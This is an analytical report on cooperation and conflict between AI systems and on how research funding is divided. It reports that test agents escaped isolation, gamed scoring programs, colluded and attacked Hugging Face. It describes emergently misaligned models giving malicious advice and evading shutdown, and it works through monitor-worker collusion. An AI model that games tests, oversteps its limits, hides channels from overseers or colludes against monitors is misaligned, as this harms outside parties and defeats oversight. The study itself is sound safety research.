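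The strongest model also doesn't always get the best terms. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. Liang and Xu found the same pattern between models from one company, but it didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. An uneven split matters to whoever pays for the agent, but it isn't the kind of conflict that worries the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), because both sides still gain from the deal.

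### Defecting unless there is a contract

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a capable model has good reason to defect, even though both players end up worse off if both do. *CoopEval* (2026) tested recent models on four games of this kind and found that they consistently defected when they played only once, whether or not they reasoned at length first. It also cites earlier reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. A model can defect in these games without making a mistake or bearing its opponent any ill will. This is a commitment problem, and better reasoning seems to make it worse.

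*CoopEval* then compared four remedies. Players could meet repeatedly, see each other's reputations, hand the decision to a mediator, or sign contracts for payments that depend on the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. The arms race from the start of this report shows how a contract works. Suppose both players agree that anyone who arms alone pays the other 2. The payoffs become:

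| | Column disarms | Column arms |
|---|---|---|
| Row disarms | −1, −1 | −1, −2 |
| Row arms | −2, −1 | −2, −2 |

Disarming now gives each player −1 and arming gives −2, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would have the same effect.

Repeated play worked much less well when an agent's partners kept changing, which makes sense because fear of retaliation restrains only players who expect to meet again. Contracts don't depend on meeting again, but someone has to enforce them. Companies have courts and banks for that, so the result supports building ordinary legal and payment systems for AI agents at least as much as research on the agents. Hostile states have no court to enforce a deal, so the harder research on credible commitment would be more useful there.

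A single cooperation rate can mislead, though. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measured how cooperation changes with the number of past rounds an agent remembers. The models it tested included two older ones from Meta, which answered without reasoning first. Llama 3.3 cooperated almost always in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Llama 4 Scout also cooperated almost always in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in another of the four games its rate was 100% with no history, 0.2% with one round, 99.3% with three, and zero with five. With 80 rounds, it averaged 67% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, about what two fully cooperative runs and one with no cooperation would produce.

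Those swings most likely come from poor skill, since it is hard to see any strategy or motive in them. A tester who had tried only a three-round history would have called the model cooperative.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The tests so far put little at stake. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player.

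The table shows how often each model reached or exceeded each level. Each percentage has a denominator of 14, because each model played both sides in the game against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strikes | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Models de-escalated after only 25% of their opponents' nuclear-level actions.

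Some of these games went wrong in the way Fearon's theory predicts for rivals who misjudge each other's resolve. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and thought GPT-5.2's earlier restraint meant its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic strikes and won. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, so its caution misled its opponents. In the game between two copies of Claude, each found the other's threats highly credible, yet they used nuclear weapons by turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. That fits Clifton's warning that making threats more credible can backfire, but it is a single game.

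The models' refusal to concede is harder to interpret. Payne suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules could also explain it. Every game had a winner, and in the games with deadlines a loss was final. Suppose a player values winning at 100 and losing at 0, and thinks a desperate strike has a 20% chance of winning. The strike is worth 20, and a concession that still ends in defeat is worth 0. If only winning counted, there was no deal that both sides preferred to fighting, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the models would behave when a compromise was worth something.

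The prompts also assigned the leaders personalities, including a risk-tolerant one, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. There is some outside evidence that the models' aggression isn't just a product of this game. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

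Newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, might behave differently, but Payne reports one sign that such habits can last. In an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, an older generation of models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when hostile opponents punished them for it. Payne sees striking parallels between these results and the nuclear games.

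These results are a reason to test AI advisers before any government relies on them. They give less reason to prefer one of the two rankings over the other, because a leader who didn't want a nuclear war would consider an adviser that started one misaligned, incompetent, or both.

### Teaching a model to be malicious by accident

Payne's models may have acted as hawks because the game encouraged it. Developers can also give a model harmful habits unintentionally, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has devoted much of its experimental work to how that happens. Some of its researchers worked with Jan Betley and others on an experiment that trained models to write code with security holes and not tell the user. Afterwards, the models gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, behaved deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.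 *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases, according to CLR's research page. The affected models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The effect went away when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the model had learned from the apparent intention behind the code rather than from the code itself.

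CLR's researchers and their collaborators later found milder triggers for misalignment. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the original test questions. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of gaming the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poems. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to evade shutdown.

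CLR's researchers also helped develop a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as a request for insecure code, and they leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already explains the behavior, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. Prompts similar to the instruction can still bring the behavior out, but CLR published a refinement in 2026 that reduces this effect.

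All of this is alignment research by almost any definition, since it concerns how one model learns and behaves. CLR is especially interested in it because of what a malicious model might do to others. But these experiments measured how models answer questions, not how they treat other agents, so they show that training can accidentally produce ill will but not that a model with this fault would make threats or refuse a good deal.

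The most dramatic results come from models that are no longer current. In a 2026 paper, Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues found a subtler bias in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They asked it how likely the AI bubble was to pop, on behalf of a user considering investing in an AI company. It gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose the influence. An adviser with this bias would be a poor guide to a fair bargain between its developer and a rival, which is a problem for plans to leave bargaining questions to later AI systems.

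The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also studied whether training a model on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, makes it spiteful in other settings. CLR said in its 2025 review that this work was not yet published, and the 2026 entries on its research page include no such result.

To see the mathematical basis for the worry, suppose a model values its own score minus *s* times its opponent's, where *s* measures spite. If the two scores always add up to 100, the model values a score of *x* at *x* − *s*(100 − *x*), which equals (1 + *s*)*x* − 100*s*. This rises with *x* at any level of spite, so a spiteful model and a selfish one prefer the same outcomes and earn the same rewards, and training doesn't favor one over the other. They can behave differently only when the total can change. In the SmartVault example, a selfish model takes 10 and leaves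 its rival 12, while a model with *s* above one quarter takes 8 to hold its rival to 4.

Whether training makes language models spiteful is an empirical question. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes training them to reason by having them play zero-sum games against themselves, and *GameSmith* (2026) scales up this self-play with synthesized games. If such training produces spite, companies might be creating a cause of conflict while trying only to improve reasoning. Testing this would be one of the more useful contributions conflict research could make now, because developers could act on either result immediately.

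### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing caused serious trouble by cooperating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them to test how well they could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages anyway, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Most of what follows comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

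Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They tried to trick the program that scored the test, and most attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scoring worked. They divided up the work, asked one another to hold off, and granted each other vetoes. Some ran experiments for the group that risked ruining their own task. METR didn't notice agents trying to free-ride on the others' work, which is the opposite of what *CoopEval* found in its one-shot games. The volunteers often had little to lose, though, because many believed they had already spoiled their own chances or had little of their budget left.

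The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher through a compromised system because it considered this social engineering. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that were active beforehand joined in. One agent ended its reasoning with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

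METR warned that its analysis relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The overall numbers are probably more trustworthy than the accounts of motives.

People who think interactions between AI systems deserve more attention can point to this incident. The agents reached milestones together that METR thinks even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. They also treated others' participation as a reason to join, which a test of one isolated agent can't reveal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected that a few agents had escaped separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she calls the incident more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and names cooperation between agents as one of the ways it was worse. This is her personal judgment, and one commenter thought the agents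 might just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks.

An alignment researcher can answer that the incident was collusion, in Hammond and colleagues' terms, and not a failure of bargaining, because the agents didn't fight over a prize or lock in incompatible demands. The collusion grew out of a fault that a single system can have, which is cheating on a test it can't pass. An agent trying to do what OpenAI wanted would have stopped, as one did, so better alignment would have prevented the attack.

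The answer is mostly right, but it gives too little weight to the number of agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting up a channel for others to find. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 86%. Making each agent ten times less likely to do it reduces the chance to about 18%, which is still high for a test that a company may run many times. If 90% of agents join a channel they find, one agent setting one up is enough to recruit hundreds. A developer would therefore want agents that rarely set up channels and also refuse to join them, and can check this only by testing agents in groups. Such a test would belong to both alignment and multi-agent research.

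The incident is much weaker evidence about conflict between rivals. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI said it didn't intend to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher told METR that the agents had received some training in collaboration. They also faced a common obstacle and had almost nothing to compete over, so their behavior doesn't show that AI systems working for competing companies or states would cooperate as readily.

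### When people do not want AI systems to cooperate

Anything that helps AI systems trust one another may also help them act together against people. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and want each to inform on the other, so the police fail if the suspects cooperate with each other. People who use one AI system to watch another are in the same position as the police. Hammond and colleagues note that a growing number of proposals for safer AI implicitly involve multiple agents, and they list collusion as a danger to schemes that set one system against another.

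Suppose a monitor earns 10 for reporting a worker that cheats, and the worker gains 30 if nobody reports it. Any payment between 10 and 30 for the monitor's silence leaves both better off. Similarly, a peace settlement can leave both sides better off than war, but here people want the deal to fail. It may fail because the monitor can't be sure that the worker will pay once the danger has passed. A reliable contract between the two systems would remove that obstacle, and contracts were among the most effective remedies in *CoopEval*.

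METR's own investigation had a similar problem. Its staff used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the incident, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They saw no specific case of it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. METR counted at least 19 agents that published keys for this purpose and 429 signed messages. Cooperation researchers recommend tools of this kind. Hammond and colleagues, for example, list secure protocols for trusted interaction as a promising remedy.

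Their list also contains a reply to the objection. They count collusion, like conflict, as a kind of failure that needs study, and recommend work on detecting and preventing it and measuring its effect on safety schemes. They also suggest limiting AI systems' power to make commitments. Studying when cooperation is harmful may make researchers better able to stop it. But that defends the field as a whole, and a particular project could still help colluders more than it helps anyone else.

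Some conflict research seems to give little help to AI systems that collude. A surrogate goal changes what a threatener destroys when bargaining fails, so it doesn't help a monitor and a worker that have already agreed to collude. Reducing spite might make a monitor slightly more willing to strike a deal, but a reliable way to make secret promises would probably have a much larger effect. General training in cooperation is more dangerous, as are tools that let systems inspect and bind one another. Critch's low score for multi-agent reinforcement learning reflected the same concern. The risk of collusion is a better reason to choose between projects than to reject all of them.

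A defender of cooperation research might add that the agents in July colluded without its help, so further research would add little to the danger. But this argument could undermine the defender's case, because it also suggests that AI systems will learn to cooperate without the research. The defense works only if collusion between copies with a common aim is easy and bargaining between rivals with different aims is hard. The existing evidence is compatible with that, but *CoopEval* and Payne tested rivals in artificial games, and nobody has seen highly capable systems bargain over large, real stakes.

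Developers who worry about both dangers could let AI systems make deals for their principals through channels that people can inspect, and deny them private ones. This would be hard to enforce. In July, the agents built their message board out of a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software.

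## How the rankings appear in research agendas, funding and staffing

Hiring and funding decisions don't always follow the way people rank research problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still describes its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems, but most of its research fellows in 2026 studied the personality traits of single language models.

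### How CLR's emphasis moved

In 2020, conflict was central to the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) own agenda and to its grants to outsiders. The past grants listed on its *CLR Fund* page include about $738,000 to six recipients for work on cooperation, bargaining or multi-agent learning between June 2020 and May 2022. The largest grant, $251,060, paid for Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan to develop ways of designing and testing AI systems that bargain. The fund's managers disagreed about the merit of this line of research but decided it was worth the risk. Other grants supported the studies of Caspar Oesterheld, who helped formally define safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and Anthony DiGiovanni, who now leads CLR's work on them.

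Since the start of 2025, the fund has listed three grants totaling about $8,000, including one for Anders Cairns Woodruff's research on emergent misalignment. A shortage of money may explain part of the fall in grantmaking, since CLR had to cut its own budget in 2023 because of a funding shortfall.

Jesse Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda, stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025. In CLR's *2025 Plans*, the staff argued that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider safety community. They therefore wanted most of CLR's research effort to go to language model experiments that outsiders could easily understand and judge. They hoped to be known as leaders in one area by the end of the year.

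CLR considered three areas: personas, how to get AI assistants to contribute to strategic research, and how models behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations. It planned to choose based on tractability, fit with the team, and opportunities for outside collaboration, and it chose personas. Experiments on negotiation would also have been legible to other safety researchers, so legibility explains why CLR moved towards experiments but not why it preferred personas. CLR's three criteria did not include which problem would do more harm.

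This choice got the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) the attention it wanted. In its 2025 review, CLR reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others had followed up its work on emergent misalignment, and that Anthropic had found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking (gaming the score used in training). CLR mentioned no comparable follow-up to its work on SPIs, the other agenda it settled on that year.

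Staff departures also affected what CLR could do. Mia Taylor became research director when Clifton left, then left herself in August 2025. CLR asked donors for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget. It planned to hire one to three researchers for the personas work, one to study when interventions are safe to carry out, and a community coordinator, but listed no post for SPIs.

In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk decided to narrow its personas agenda to malevolent personas, the kind its staff consider most relevant to s-risks. Six of its eight summer fellows worked on personas, one on broader s-risk strategy, and one on SPIs with a mentor from outside the center. Its staff also supervised 15 trainees in an outside mentoring program, all on experimental projects about how training generalizes.

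CLR attributes slow progress on SPIs to "our very limited capacity on this agenda". In August it ran a four-week online course to find people who could work on them, and it now plans to hire for SPI research. CLR would be unlikely to do either if it had lost interest in SPIs. A simpler explanation that fits the numbers is that CLR has more people who can supervise experiments than game theory.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has not yet published a review of 2026. Its *Transparency* (2026) page, which it updated in October, covers activities and finances only up to 2025.

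### The forecast that industry would do the work

Companies might have left CLR little to add on multi-agent learning in any case. Critch predicted in 2020 that the field would soon stop being neglected. He scored ten research areas for how helpful they were and how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020, and guessed how neglected they would be in 2030. The table below shows six of them. I added the last two columns, which multiply helpfulness by neglect to show how much his forecast matters to someone choosing a field.

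| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 | Product, 2020 | Product, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 | 56 | 40 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 48 | 16 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 35 | 28 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 21 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

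Critch expected advertisers to keep paying for preference learning, which tells them what customers want. Multi-agent learning gives developers training tasks that keep getting harder without anyone designing them, because the agents play against opponents that are also improving. Critch saw little reason to expect the field to become more "civic-minded" as it grew.

Agent foundations is the study of what an agent is and how it should decide, drawing on decision theory and game theory. Critch expected companies to mostly neglect it. Research on SPIs belongs to this field, and Critch named the group of Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author, as one of its three main centers. Judging by his scores, companies will do the part of conflict research that involves training systems to interact, but the theory of how rivals avoid destructive conflict will stay neglected.

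As of October 2026, the first half of this forecast looks right. Researchers now use self-play to teach language models to reason, as in *SPIRAL* and *GameSmith*, and OpenAI had given some training in collaboration to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The second half fits CLR's difficulty in finding people to work on SPIs.

But the zero for 2030 applies only to the field as a whole. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. Google DeepMind wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. A leading AI company would have little reason to pay outsiders for this research if industry were already doing enough of it.

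The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* calls for work on agents that different people or companies deploy, but acknowledges that most current systems are teams of agents under a single actor. That actor wants its own agents to work well together and will pay for it. Critch's argument about industry is weakest for interactions between different companies' agents, because nobody in particular is responsible for them.

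Someone who accepts Critch's forecast should avoid general multi-agent training and choose work that companies won't do. The Cooperative AI Foundation applies the same test to grants, telling applicants it is very unlikely to fund projects with significant commercial value.

### Who pays for cooperative AI

The foundation began with a $15 million commitment in 2021 from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures. In September 2021 the nonprofit also committed $3 million to help set up Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum, an online forum of the effective altruism movement.

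The foundation still depends heavily on that donor. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) describes a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic, of which $3.0 million arrived that year. At roughly $1.27 to the pound, that $3.0 million matches the foundation's entire donation income for 2024. The figures below come from the Charity Commission's public record, *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.

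| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million |
| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million |
| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million |

In 2024 the foundation seemed to be short of research projects that fit its aims rather than short of money. It received just over 350 grant applications and funded three, for £657,000 in total, while two more were awaiting revisions. It ended the year with £2.7 million in unrestricted cash, although its own policy required only about £150,000. It then made its guidelines more specific and introduced a short first round of applications, hoping to fund more projects. Its new fellowship for doctoral students attracted 150 applicants, and reviewers rated about 30% of the applications relevant and high-quality. The foundation offered places to 16 applicants, half of them with full funding.

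Macroscopic connects the foundation to people who prioritize s-risks. It also funds CLR, and Clifton moved from running CLR to being a grantmaker at Macroscopic. He joined the foundation's board in June 2025. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) lists Macroscopic's focus areas as conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare. All three are among the causes of s-risk that CLR and Baumann discuss. The same page puts Macroscopic's 2025 grants at around $30 million. Macroscopic's own profile in Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives up to $100 million a year, but that includes investments and work on animal welfare. The profile describes Macroscopic's goal as a future guided by reason and compassion, which people with many different moral views could support.

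By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed 12 grants worth roughly $3.1 million. None of the summaries mentions suffering, and the foundation's research is not a disguised program on s-risks. Harvard's Ariel Procaccia received $233,264 to study how one AI system could serve a group of people who disagree. Another grant funded a project in Bonn on how learning agents come to cooperate in problems like climate change. A $450,000 grant to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine funded research on how language models negotiate and deceive. The grants closest to CLR's interests include $500,000 for Conitzer's lab and $347,424 for Wellman and a colleague, whom CLR had thought worth backing in 2021.

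The foundation has also paid for some of CLR's experiments on whether training makes models spiteful. Macroscopic has ties to the other side of the dispute too, as an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's Dario Amodei sat on the foundation's board until March 2025.

The foundation lists nine staff on its website. Its size is weak evidence of what AI safety researchers in general believe, since it mostly reflects how much its dominant donor, Macroscopic, was willing to give and how many suitable projects applied. The $10 million call of 2026 is better evidence of wider interest, because its sponsors also include Schmidt Sciences, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org.

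### The larger sums for alignment and oversight

The new call is small beside some programs that aim to keep AI systems under human control.

| Program | Money | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent call, 2026 | Up to $10 million | Risks from agents that different actors deploy |
| The Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Alignment, with grants in many disciplines |
| LawZero | C$300 million | A system that monitors and restrains AI agents |

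In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the project's subjects include economics and game theory, so some of the money may go to people who could also work on cooperative AI. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, will use $300 million from Canada and Germany to pay for researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Training and running large models costs far more than proving theorems about bargaining, so a bigger budget doesn't necessarily mean a higher priority.

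Oversight and cooperative AI research are also hard to separate. LawZero's system would monitor other AI systems, and Hammond and colleagues warn that such schemes can fail if the systems collude. A funder would classify the project as oversight, but its success depends partly on how two AI systems treat each other.

The same difficulty affects the most prominent recent list of technical priorities, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its executive summary puts three kinds of research first: preventing and preparing for misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and evaluating and controlling systems that resist oversight.

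Bengio and colleagues sort priorities into seven policy areas. None is conflict between AI systems, but some of them include multi-agent work. Under the economy, they recommend adversarial testing of several agents working together, and under cyber risk, they recommend monitoring groups of agents to catch coordinated attacks. A companion report on managing AI agents makes "multi-agent stability" one of its ten principles, alongside principles such as human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. The report describes practices for multi-agent systems as among the less mature ones.

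In a recommendation that spans all seven areas, Bengio and colleagues call for hardware that lets companies or states prove they are honoring commitments without revealing their secrets. If such hardware works, it could solve the kind of commitment problem that Fearon described in bargaining between states. The paper proposes it as a way to manage AI risks jointly and doesn't mention war between AI systems, so someone who searched the document for "conflict" or "bargaining" could miss it.

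The list also covers only technical research, so it leaves out policy work, which people such as Shulman would put first. Because it presents points a large group could agree on, it is unlikely to include a strong view held by a few contributors.

### Counting people and asking them

Counting researchers by topic would also run into these classification problems. CLR's work on emergent misalignment counts as alignment research if sorted by method, but as conflict research if sorted by the risks its staff worry about. Dafoe and colleagues had to sort papers by keyword in 2020 and warned that the method was rough.

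Even a perfect count of projects would not show how people rank the two fields. Suppose a funder can pay for 20 projects and thinks a good conflict project does 5 units of good and a good alignment project 2. If only three good conflict proposals arrive, the funder supports those three and 17 alignment projects. An observer who saw 85% of the projects going to alignment might conclude that the funder ranks it first. Another funder might think alignment is by far the bigger problem but give all 20 grants to conflict research because it expects companies to pay for alignment.

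Careers are also a misleading guide to how researchers rank these problems. Johannes Treutlein received about $145,000 from CLR's fund for a master's degree centered on multi-agent learning, and by 2026 he was working with Jan Betley on how a model's own values leak into its advice. He may have changed his mind about which problem matters more, or he may have moved because there were experiments to run. Former CLR summer fellows have also joined the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, which mostly work on alignment and control.

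In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, answered questions about how their community should divide its resources. They rated whether each risk should get more or less, on a scale from −2 to +2. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

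| Risk or field | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power | +0.78 |
| Making good futures better | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The slight preference for spending less on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards spending more. Respondents also picked up to three of 14 kinds of work that they thought most deserved significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between the United States and China. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it.

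These leaders mostly wanted the next resources to go to institutions, which is close to Shulman's view, so they were not defending alignment research against a rival technical field. Their concern about people using AI to seize power also overlaps with Macroscopic's interest in malevolent actors and CLR's fear of a cruel dictator. The headline results include nothing on bargaining or conflict between AI systems, so they don't show how the leaders would rank those topics.

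The answers are also ambiguous about alignment. Someone who thinks every risk deserves more money can answer "more" for all of them, but someone who assumes a fixed budget has to answer "less" for at least one. That respondent may choose misaligned AI because it already gets the most money, and could still think it is the greatest danger.

Critics of the survey objected that the organizers had invited people who already thought alike and given them memos on AI-enabled takeovers. One critic named five schools of thought outside that group, including researchers who study safety as a multi-agent and political problem. An attendee replied that about half of these schools were decently represented.
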